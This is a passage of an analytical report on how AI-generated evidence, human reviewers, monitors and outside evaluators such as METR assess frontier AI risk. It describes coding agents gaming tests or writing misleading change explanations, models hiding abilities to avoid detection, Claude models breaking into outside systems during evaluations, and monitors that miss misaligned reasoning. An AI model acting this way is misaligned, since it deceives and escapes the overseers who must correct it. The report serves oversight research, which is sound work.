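Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to behave in particular ways and found that the models could describe their new tendencies. For instance, a model trained on examples of risky choices described itself as fond of risk, although none of the examples included such a description. Asking a coding agent to describe itself might similarly reveal a tendency that its developer had trained into it by accident.

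Binder and colleagues (2025) tested introspection more directly. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour and another to predict the first model's behaviour from records of it. The first model did better, which suggests that it had some information about itself that the records didn't contain. But it did better only on simple tasks, such as predicting a feature of its own short answer. These are much simpler than predicting what an agent will do after three hours of failed tests.

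Lindsey (2026) altered a model's internal activations while it was working and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The model sometimes detected the change and could sometimes name the idea it represented. Lindsey describes the ability as unreliable and dependent on context.

So a model's account of its own tendencies is a reasonable starting point, but it needs to be checked against the model's behavior. The company could ask its agent how often it would edit the repository's settings to get a change merged, then run the scenario a few hundred times and compare. An agent might answer "never" and believe it, insofar as models believe things, because it takes the question to be about what a good agent should do, while in the real situation it has a deadline and a broken test, and nothing mentions ethics.

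### Why models put existential risk at 10%

Researchers can ask a model about AI in general as well as about itself. Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The wording came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, so the models' answers can be compared directly with the researchers'.

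Each model had to give a probability, a range that it was 90% confident contained the right figure, the most likely cause from a list of four, and a short explanation. Kauk asked each model the question five times at each of its reasoning settings, with no web access. The 3,330 requests cost about $35.

| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
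| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The models agreed with one another far more than the researchers did. They also agreed about the cause, naming loss of control over AI in 88% of answers, competitive pressure in 10%, and deliberate misuse or failures within organisations in almost none.

The estimate varied most clearly with price, which Kauk used as a rough stand-in for ability. It rose from 7.0% for a typical cheap model to 13.2% for a typical expensive one. Models from Chinese developers gave slightly higher estimates than American ones. Newer models' estimates were closer together than older models' but no higher. More reasoning made almost no difference to the estimate, although at the maximum setting the top of the models' ranges rose by 2.7 points.

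These answers are much better evidence about the models' training text than about the risk. The survey question and its published results may well have been in the training data, and 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk thinks the 10% plausibly reflects an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers trained the models to behave. That would explain why the models agree so closely on a question that divides experts. If the models had worked out the answer themselves, one would also expect more reasoning to change it.

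The increase with price is harder to explain this way. More capable models might represent the abilities of AI systems more accurately and therefore give higher estimates of the danger. But they might also just have memorized different texts, or reproduce the same ones more faithfully, and price is only loosely related to ability. Kauk suggests that researchers could check whether a model's estimate follows its measured abilities, and that developers could leave published estimates out of the training data and check whether models still give 10%. Until someone runs these tests, the price trend shows only that the estimate depends on the model.

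The number of models doesn't make the figure more trustworthy either. If their errors were as closely correlated as those of Kohli's nine judges, 241 models would count as about 2.5 independent opinions. The true number is unknown, because we can't measure how correlated the errors are from a single question with no known answer. The study also used only one English prompt, and other wordings or languages might produce different figures.

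An official who asks three companies' chatbots the question will probably get three answers near 10%, and could easily take the second and third as confirmation of the first. Kauk warns that AI systems may in this way give the impression of a consensus about AI risk that doesn't exist among people.

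## What human reviewers add and miss

A human reviewer can notice things that several similar models would all miss, but only in the material the reviewer sees. When the company's coding agent finishes a task, it opens a pull request, a proposed change that waits for someone's approval. The engineer who reviews it sees the changed lines, the test results and the agent's explanation of its work. The agent's three hours of commands and failed attempts are in a log that the engineer may never open. Someone who receives a monitor's alert or a ranked list of risks is in a similar position. They can accept it, reject it or investigate, and investigating takes by far the longest.

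*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers. When reviewing an agent's code, 56% said they inspect the changed lines, but only 20% said they log or audit the agent's actions. Over two thirds agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the amount of code that agents write. The most advanced AI companies have the same problem. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* reports that people at Anthropic review roughly thirty summaries a week from the monitoring of its internal agents.

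### CriticGPT and invented bugs

OpenAI ran an early experiment on whether a model could help people find faults in another model's work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write critiques of ChatGPT's code. They tested it on two kinds of bug. Contractors inserted some by hand and were asked to check that a critic model missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The others were ChatGPT's own mistakes, which contractors had already caught in ordinary work. These natural bugs were therefore easier for people to find, and they were also less severe.

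CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. For naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, without knowing who had written each one. But CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints far more often than people did.

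Other reviewers edited CriticGPT's draft. These teams found about as many problems as CriticGPT did alone, and invented fewer. The reviewers often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so they seem to have improved its precision much more than its recall.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly low rating. This comparison favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers it had criticised, and a convincing critique could lower a rating even if it was wrong.

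Critiques also stopped helping when the problems got harder. In one test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide, without running the code, which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem worked. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference, probably because it couldn't find the bugs either.

### Following the model when it is wrong

A reviewer who has read the model's verdict may accept it too readily, which is called automation bias. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

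In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested 192 people on questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5, and could then change their answers. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Its direct answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

People alone were right 55% of the time and the model 75%. People who had talked to the model were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better to copy its answers. They trusted it too much in some cases and too little in others. The model's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, and people still got 72 of these right, but they must also have got about 100 questions wrong that the model had right.

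Even the 72 successes overstate how well people caught the model's errors. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 12, the person learned nothing useful, made a lucky slip or had another source for the answer. In the remaining 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning the model in different ways, which is closer to what a company wants from a reviewer.

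In a second study, people researched GPT-4's answers online. They became more confident in those answers afterwards, including the wrong ones.

GPT-3.5 is an old model and the participants weren't experts, but the result fits a wider pattern. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were in making decisions, while teams did better at creating content. Teams tended to outperform both partners when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI help in safety engineering, cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's ability. The brainstorming study by Govers and colleagues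 may reflect a similar pattern, since AI helped teams assessing a chatbot more than teams assessing kidney allocation.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

A company can get more from combining AI and human reviewers by giving people only the cases the AI is likely to get wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. For each sentence, their AI fact-checker searched the web and judged the sentence accurate or inaccurate, 50 times over. Its confidence was the share of verdicts that agreed. Sentences with a confidence of 62% or lower went to people.

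| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with uncertain cases decided by people | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

Only 280 sentences went to people. A majority vote of people was right on 71.3% of these and the AI on 60.5%, so people did better on these sentences, though much worse overall.

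Jain and colleagues then varied which parts of the AI's work people saw. Seeing its search results and chosen quotations made people more accurate when its verdict was right and no less accurate when it was wrong. Adding its reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy further when the AI was right but led them to accept its verdict when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Warnings that the AI might be mistaken didn't stop people from accepting its wrong verdicts.

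The last gain in the table, from 89.3% to 91.3%, may be partly due to practice. The people who saw the evidence took part later, and many could have done the task before. In a final round, accuracy without assistance had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and showing people the evidence no longer helped. Showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than giving them no help, so a display that helps new reviewers could harm experienced ones.

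Another approach is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared 448 debates about COVID-19 claims with 448 sessions in which a single AI adviser argued one side. People judged the claims more accurately after the debates, while the single adviser could make them more confident even when they stayed wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also reports that debate helped human judges.

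But Jain and colleagues found that people who read a one-round debate were no more accurate than people who had no help, and less accurate than people who saw only the evidence. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, reading arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong but gave no significant advantage overall. These results can all be true, because it is easier for arguments on both sides to improve on a single persuasive adviser than on a plain list of sources. The list of sources is the more relevant comparison for a company that can show its reviewers the records.

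### Do reviewers become less careful over time?

Most of these experiments lasted a few hours, whereas an engineer might review the same agent's code every day for a year. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, they approved more of this code, while approval of code written by people fell. This suggests they weren't becoming more lenient in general.

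The rise in approvals could be automation bias, but the agents also received updates during the study, so their work may have deserved more approvals. An analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code, which doesn't suggest that they approve AI code without scrutiny. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers are more careful with AI code or that the code has more faults.

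### The agent's explanation and the agent's tests

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026) examines how review can weaken even if nobody is careless. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the nonprofit SaferAI, with two independent colleagues, applied three safety methods to an imaginary AI company whose staff use a coding agent. The methods included STPA and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variation in people's and machines' work can add up to a dangerous result even when each part does its job.

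One pattern they describe is *rationale-anchored review*. Suppose the agent removes a login test and writes, "Removed an outdated test for the old login page." The engineer reads this first, sees that the change does remove a login test, and so approves it without asking whether the test was outdated. Carlucci and colleagues argue that more time wouldn't solve this, because a careful reviewer also starts from the agent's account.

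A second pattern, *codebase saturation*, develops over months. Suppose the agent tends to write tests that replace the real database with a stand-in that always responds correctly. Each test is defensible, and engineers approve them. After a year, most of the company's tests follow this pattern. New engineers assume it is the house style, and the agent, which reads the existing code before each task, writes more of the same. The tests now miss faults that appear only with the real database, and a reviewer who compares a new change with the rest of the code will find nothing unusual.

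The monitor may be too late to help. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring delay is about 30 minutes. By then, an engineer could have merged the change, relying mainly on the agent's explanation and a colleague's endorsement.

Carlucci and colleagues did a structured analysis of public documents, not an experiment. They had no access to any company's operations and did not confirm that either pattern occurs. They used a language model to suggest candidate patterns and discarded some of its suggestions because they didn't hold up. FRAM assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent that writes misleading explanations on purpose.

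Some outside evidence supports the first pattern. People in the Google DeepMind experiments relied too heavily on the AI's verdict when they were also shown its reasoning. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research that found an association between how agents described their changes and whether maintainers merged them, though better changes may also come with better descriptions. The second pattern is plausible but has less evidence to support it. A company could check for it by planting the same set of faults in its software every few months and counting how many its tests catch.

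### Can an AI system talk a reviewer into approval?

An AI system might also persuade the person meant to check it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, AI raised donations to a charity by about three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

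The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the number of claims they make. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human message lengths and typing speeds, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

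Only part of this applies to reviewing evidence about risk. The participants were members of the public discussing politics with an AI instructed to persuade them. An engineer reviewing a pull request can check an agent's claims by opening the log or running the code. Being persuaded is also not a failure if the agent is right. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the judgement of human auditors as a concern, but they didn't test it.

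The finding about volume matters most here because safety documents are long and reviewers have little time. If a model drafts a safety case with 40 factual claims, four of them false, and a member of the release committee checks five at random, there is about a 57% chance that all five are true. The unchecked claims may still make the case seem stronger. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following months, but that decline doesn't help if the committee votes the same afternoon.

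### Four remedies

**Showing records before summaries** has the best experimental support, from a study by Jain and colleagues. But the AI in that study chose the quotations, so people didn't see a complete record, and the benefit disappeared with practice. For experienced reviewers, hiding the verdict may matter more than showing extra evidence. Jain and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people relied less on bad advice if they had to make a decision before seeing it. The company could show its engineer the changed lines and the command log, then ask for a provisional decision before revealing the agent's explanation. This would slow the review of legitimate changes, so it makes most sense for risky changes, such as those that remove a test.

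**Blind second reviews**, in which another person judges the same work without seeing the first verdict, have indirect support. In the Google DeepMind study, the majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 75.1% for one person. A majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time if people's errors were independent, so people evidently share errors too, perhaps because some sentences are hard for everyone. As another rough guide, second contractors in the CriticGPT study gave a low rating to only 6% of the answers that the first had called flawless. A second review is therefore worth paying for when a mistake would be serious, but it won't catch most of what the first reviewer found difficult.

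Inserting known faults shows how much reviewers miss. Without the bugs that McAleese and colleagues inserted, nobody would have known how many bugs experienced contractors were overlooking. Their study doesn't show whether reviewers who expect planted faults become more careful. The company would need to plant a fair number of faults to get a precise estimate. If an engineer catches 14 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 70%, but the plausible range runs from about 46% to 88%. The company would also need to ensure that nobody can release a planted fault by accident.

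**Random samples** include cases that nobody would otherwise check. In the best version of the Google DeepMind system, roughly 165 of the 1,918 verdicts were still wrong. About 125 of these were on sentences where the AI was confident and no person checked, so better displays for reviewers couldn't have helped correct them. A check of 100 randomly chosen confident verdicts would have found about eight errors, enough to show that the AI could be confident and wrong.

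Sampling could also help explain why reviewers approve more of an agent's code over time. The company could take 200 changes that its engineers approved in January and 200 from December, remove the dates and the agent's explanations, and have other engineers review them thoroughly. If faults are more common in the December changes, the original reviewers have probably become less careful, and if faults are less common, the agent has probably improved.

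## Conflicts of interest and independent checks

The engineers who recheck the coding agent's changes work for the company that wants to release the agent. If they find that quality has slipped, the release may be delayed and a competitor may release first. Everyone who assesses their own employer's models is under some pressure of this kind, however honest they are. When the developer's own model produces part of the evidence, there may be a second conflict of interest, because a misaligned model could also gain from a favourable assessment.

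### How the two conflicts combine

Anthropic told investors that new models drive its customers' usage and therefore its revenue (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). An assessment that delays a release therefore costs money. Developers sometimes accept that cost. In a letter that thezvi reprints, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company had models of its Mythos class in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He thinks the company probably gave up a good part of a several-month lead by waiting. Amodei was giving his own account in reply to a critic, but the delay itself is documented.

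A model's possible interest is harder to establish. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers a report in which Anthropic considered nine ways that a misaligned Claude Opus 4 could make a later catastrophe more likely. These included doing all safety research badly and sabotaging particular pieces of it. Anthropic argued that a model would gain little by pretending to be weak, since the company would then use it less and trust it with less. METR disagreed, arguing that a model might hide its abilities to avoid detection, or to mislead researchers about the longer-term trend while it waited for a better opportunity. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was low.

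The developer has an incentive to make its model look safe, and a misaligned model would have the same incentive. When the developer uses its own model to assess safety, the people who should be suspicious of a reassuring answer were also hoping for it.

Suppose the company has a model check 100 behaviours of its coding agent, ten of which are real problems. The model reports eight of the ten and raises three false alarms. Each of these 11 reports could delay the release, so engineers recheck them all. They dismiss the three false alarms and, by mistake, one real problem, so the company's report lists seven problems. Nobody rechecks the 89 clean results, which include the two problems the model missed.

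Each of those checks was reasonable, but rechecking only the findings of a problem can only lower the number of problems reported. The report would look the same whether the model had missed the two problems through ignorance or hidden them on purpose. The company can fix this without deciding which happened, but it has to recheck some of the findings of no problem just as carefully.

### The R&D Automation Index

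In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to Anthropic's post on measuring the pace of AI development. People still supervised this work. Anthropic acknowledges in the post that its own models made the ratings, so Claude helped judge its own share of the work.

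The bias could go in either direction. A model that favours its own work might overstate its role, and even a fair rater could do the same because of the records. Suppose a researcher spends a morning deciding which experiment is worth running, then types two sentences. Claude writes the code, runs the experiment and drafts the results. The transcript contains thousands of lines from Claude and almost nothing from the researcher, so a rater could easily conclude that Claude led the work.

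A misaligned model that wanted to avoid attention would have the opposite motive, and would rate its own contribution too low.

Anthropic could both gain and lose from a high figure. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* describes the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems build better AI systems. A high figure fits that plan and may please investors. It also supports Amodei's public call for the industry to slow down. But it raises the question of whether Anthropic has reached the automated R&D threshold in its own safety policy. Critics can also cite it, as Nathan Calvin did when he included the 26% in a list of reasons to question the company's commitment to safety.

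Judge errors distort the index in the same way as they distort the coding agent's cheating rate, so the same correction applies. Wrongly crediting Claude with work that people led would have raised the index in February, when it was under 1%, so the rater's false positive rate must have been about 1% or less. If it was still 1% in August, the true share was at least (0.26 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01), or about 25%. If the rater also recognised only 70% of the work that Claude led, the true share was about 36%. So if the rater's error rates stayed the same, it was more likely to understate Claude's role than to exaggerate it.

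The weak point is the assumption that the errors were steady, because mixed work, like the researcher's experiment, was probably much rarer in February. If half the work in August was mixed, and the rater wrongly credited Claude with 30% of that mixed work, 15 of the 26 percentage points would be errors.

An outside evaluator could check the model's ratings with a modest amount of work. Suppose the evaluator draws 400 pieces of work at random, of which the model had rated 104 as led by Claude. Reviewers who can also see the researchers' notes reject 20 of those and add 15 from the other 296. The corrected share is 99 out of 400, or about 25%, with a plausible range of 21% to 29%. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take 100 hours. The evaluator would also learn whether the model tends to overcount or undercount work led by Claude, which can't be determined from the overall figure.

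Asking staff instead of Claude wouldn't remove the problem, because people are poor judges of this too. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, employees using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Over the past year, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models rose only about 1.9 times as fast as before. The two numbers measure different things and needn't match, but few outsiders would base their plans on the employees' estimate.

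### Claude's part in the Risk Reports

Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which set out its evidence that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the February 2026 report, the section on automated R&D relied mainly on people. Anthropic surveyed 16 members of staff because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the automated tests. AI had a larger role in the safeguards listed in the report, which include automatic monitoring of how staff use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and monitoring of pull requests.

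Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, Model 2. Its case against hidden misalignment rests partly on the company's alignment assessment. Anthropic routinely uses Petri for these assessments, so AI auditors and judges presumably produced some of the evidence. The company's case that it would contain any misbehaviour depends partly on automated monitoring of internal use, training and evaluations. A section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment" comes right after the overall risk rating.

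Anthropic deserves credit for labelling this review openly, and a model may well be good at finding contradictions in 186 pages. If Claude objects that a claim assumes someone reads alerts at the weekend, a person can check the rota, so it doesn't matter who raised the point. Claude's approval is much less useful, because a safe model would probably approve a sound assessment, and so would a dangerous model that wanted people to believe it.

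The August ratings are some evidence that commercial interest didn't dictate the result. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also revised a rating for chemical and biological weapons after it found the eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The rating for automated R&D stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less sure of it. None of these changes helps sell a model, though a company can still release models with a "low" rating.

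Claude has also produced evidence about its own misconduct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. An outside partner had built the evaluations, and a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three cases in July, after an AI-driven search of about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic came across that set in August while preparing files for METR, and found the fourth case in it.

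The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It used a simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, to pick out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Finding the four again is a weak test of the search. A search that misses three in ten such incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Claude also never read the 98% of transcripts that the simple scan had filtered out. Anthropic could learn more by planting a few dozen staged break-ins among the 481 million and counting how many the search finds. The missing files turned up because someone outside the company was about to read them, which is the more practical lesson.

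### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States has to describe the risks it faces. In Anthropic's filing of October 2026, 93 of the 335 pages cover risks, and several of those risks concern the methods described here.

Anthropic warned that AI models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the filing's warning that, with AI contributing to the company's research, the technology could also advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that Anthropic's classifiers and monitors may go out of date, and that people may get around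 them or accidentally switch them off. The company also can't guarantee that it will recognise which abilities it should restrict.

In an earlier version of the prospectus, which Reuters saw in September, Anthropic wrote that models' possible awareness of evaluations "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". According to Wang and Soni, the company also said that the returns on its safety spending were uncertain, and didn't disclose how much it spends. It had said separately that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety work in a sample week in July.

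Lawyers list every risk they can think of, partly so that shareholders can't later complain that they weren't warned. The filing is therefore poor evidence of how likely any of these failures is, but better evidence that Anthropic considers them possible. Investors would do well to compare it with the more confident passages in the company's safety documents.

The filing also describes who could overrule management. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to keep the company to its mission. On thezvi's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and it looks more like a safeguard for good corporate governance than for AI safety. If that is right, the people who can stop a release largely own the company that would profit from it.

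### What METR could see, and what it concluded

METR, the nonprofit that examined rogue deployments and the Hugging Face incident, has reviewed more of Anthropic's evidence than any other outsider named here. Its terms have varied a good deal:

| What METR reviewed | What it saw | Anthropic's rights over the text | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| February report, automated R&D | Survey questions, an internal review, written answers | Veto and redaction; it redacted nothing | Risk very low, but the report's evidence was inadequate |
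| August report, misalignment | Only Anthropic's internal version of the report | Veto and redaction; it redacted nothing | Risk low, with doubts about the method |
| August report, automated R&D | A private version and extensive internal data | Redaction, which METR could disclose | Risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |
| Pace of AI research, October | About 11 weeks of internal data, and staff interviews | Redaction, which METR could disclose | Progress about twice as fast as before |

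METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is the most revealing because it shows how a survey's design can produce a reassuring answer. Anthropic asked 16 of its employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and the unanimous result would have given Anthropic no good reason to be reassured.

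Five of the 16 survey participants first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic went back to those five, but not to the other 11, and then reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. This is the same one-sided rechecking that hid two problems in the coding agent example. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. The survey's title also named the safety level it was meant to rule out, and the questions in its key table were about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

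One of the five never gave a direct answer, even after the follow-up. In its original review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for counting this as a "no". METR dropped the criticism from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report, but published both versions so readers could see what had changed.

METR also criticized the argument that the survey was meant to support. Anthropic had reasoned that the risk was low if Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research. METR replied that AI could speed up progress enormously without full automation, for instance by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. By November, METR had concluded that something like a mild form of this was happening at Anthropic.

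METR accepted the "very low" rating anyway, because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests had shown the limits of Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field of science. That evidence is good, but most of it became available only after release, so it couldn't have supported the decision to release the model.

### METR's doubts about the AI-assisted evidence

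METR (2026) came to a similar view in March, when it reviewed a separate Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It disagreed mainly with the alignment assessment. The model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so the assessment may have missed other cases too.

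In its 2025 review, METR pressed Anthropic for evidence of how it checked the accuracy of its monitors, and for details of any training that might have made the model's written reasoning less informative. METR thought that Opus 4 could be doing some "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, simple enough that the model needn't write it down, and that Anthropic was perhaps overconfident about its monitoring as a result. This doubt about recall, or how much of the misaligned reasoning the monitors catch, applies directly to automated audits.

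Such questions can improve a report before anyone else reads it. An earlier version of the 2025 review raised six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version raised three significant issues and nine minor ones. Anthropic had fixed some of the problems in the meantime, though a few of the issues in the published version were new.

METR reviewed the misalignment and automated R&D sections of the August report separately. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. They could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but they couldn't open the transcripts to check an AI judge's scores. According to thezvi, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk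 was low.

The other review had much better access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She said that, on her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, the models seemed to have already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

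Thresholds matter because they are supposed to trigger action regardless of what the company prefers. A developer and an outsider can agree that nothing terrible is likely this month and still disagree about whether it is time to act, and the developer would have to pay for any action.

### The redactions

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on the same deep access. METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so readers have to trust METR's judgement where a second opinion would help.

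Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, increasing the risk.

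This argument is fair but also convenient, since the same redactions serve both safety and commercial interests. A second evaluator, chosen by someone else but bound to the same secrecy, could check METR's interpretation without publishing the roadmap. METR was at least free to disclose that redactions had affected its findings, which is much better than a report with undisclosed gaps.

METR also has a conflict of interest. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but developers give it access and free use of their models. An evaluator that depends on invitations could lose them by being too harsh. The criticism of the staff survey suggests that METR hasn't become too lenient, and Anthropic allowed that criticism to be published even though it had a veto.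 METR was also free to say throughout that it was working on that review, so outsiders would have noticed if it had never been published.

### Embedded evaluators, the accord and the new laws

METR's reviews suggest four questions to ask about any independent check: who pays for it, who decides what to examine, who can stop publication, and whether anyone examines the evidence that the developer's own AI produced. No arrangement now available settles all four.

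**Embedded evaluators** are outsiders who work inside a developer with continuing access. Amodei proposed them in September 2026, and Anthropic committed to having them regardless of what its rivals did. OpenAI promised to do the same. McCandlish says the scheme is separate from METR's work. Jurkovic and colleagues expect the terms of METR's future reviews to be different now that Anthropic has announced wider access.

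An evaluator can best examine AI-produced evidence from inside the company, where it can draw its own sample of Claude's ratings and read the instructions Claude received. Independence is harder to arrange. The consulting firm Accenture, for example, has commercial ties to Anthropic, and a firm in that position could lose business by publishing an unwelcome finding, even if nobody paid it for the evaluation. Paying evaluators through a common fund would help, as would a rule letting them choose what to examine and publish their conclusions without permission.

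Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with President Trump on 29 September. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an accord to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can ignore them or find another auditor. An auditor of internal controls might also confirm that a monitor exists and that someone receives its alerts, without measuring what the monitor misses.

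Illinois will require audits from 2028. A legal duty has a clear advantage over METR's position because developers can't decline to take part. But if the developer hires and pays the auditor, as companies do for financial audits, a commercial conflict remains, because a strict auditor may not get the next contract. The scope of the audit matters just as much. If auditors check only whether a developer followed its own procedures, and those procedures were to have Claude review the evidence, the developer passes once Claude has done the review, and someone still has to check whether Claude was right.

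California's registry of auditors could make it easier to see which auditors are qualified and which have a business relationship with the company under review. Registration alone doesn't give auditors access to anything or protect them if they publish unfavorable findings.

The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for qualified independent evaluators to test its signatories' most capable models, in addition to the developers' own tests. Exceptions include models similar to one already shown to be safe enough and developers that have looked for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The developer appoints the evaluator. Its full reports go to the EU's AI Office, while the public may get only a summary. The code also calls for evaluations to be valid and reproducible. This standard should apply equally to tests scored by an AI judge, provided that the AI Office asks for the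 judge's error rates.

The coding agent company could adopt most of the useful terms without waiting for a law. It could let the evaluator choose which sessions to recheck, pay the evaluator in advance regardless of the result, and agree in writing that the company may remove trade secrets from the evaluator's report but not conclusions.

### Do outsiders have enough access, and enough time?

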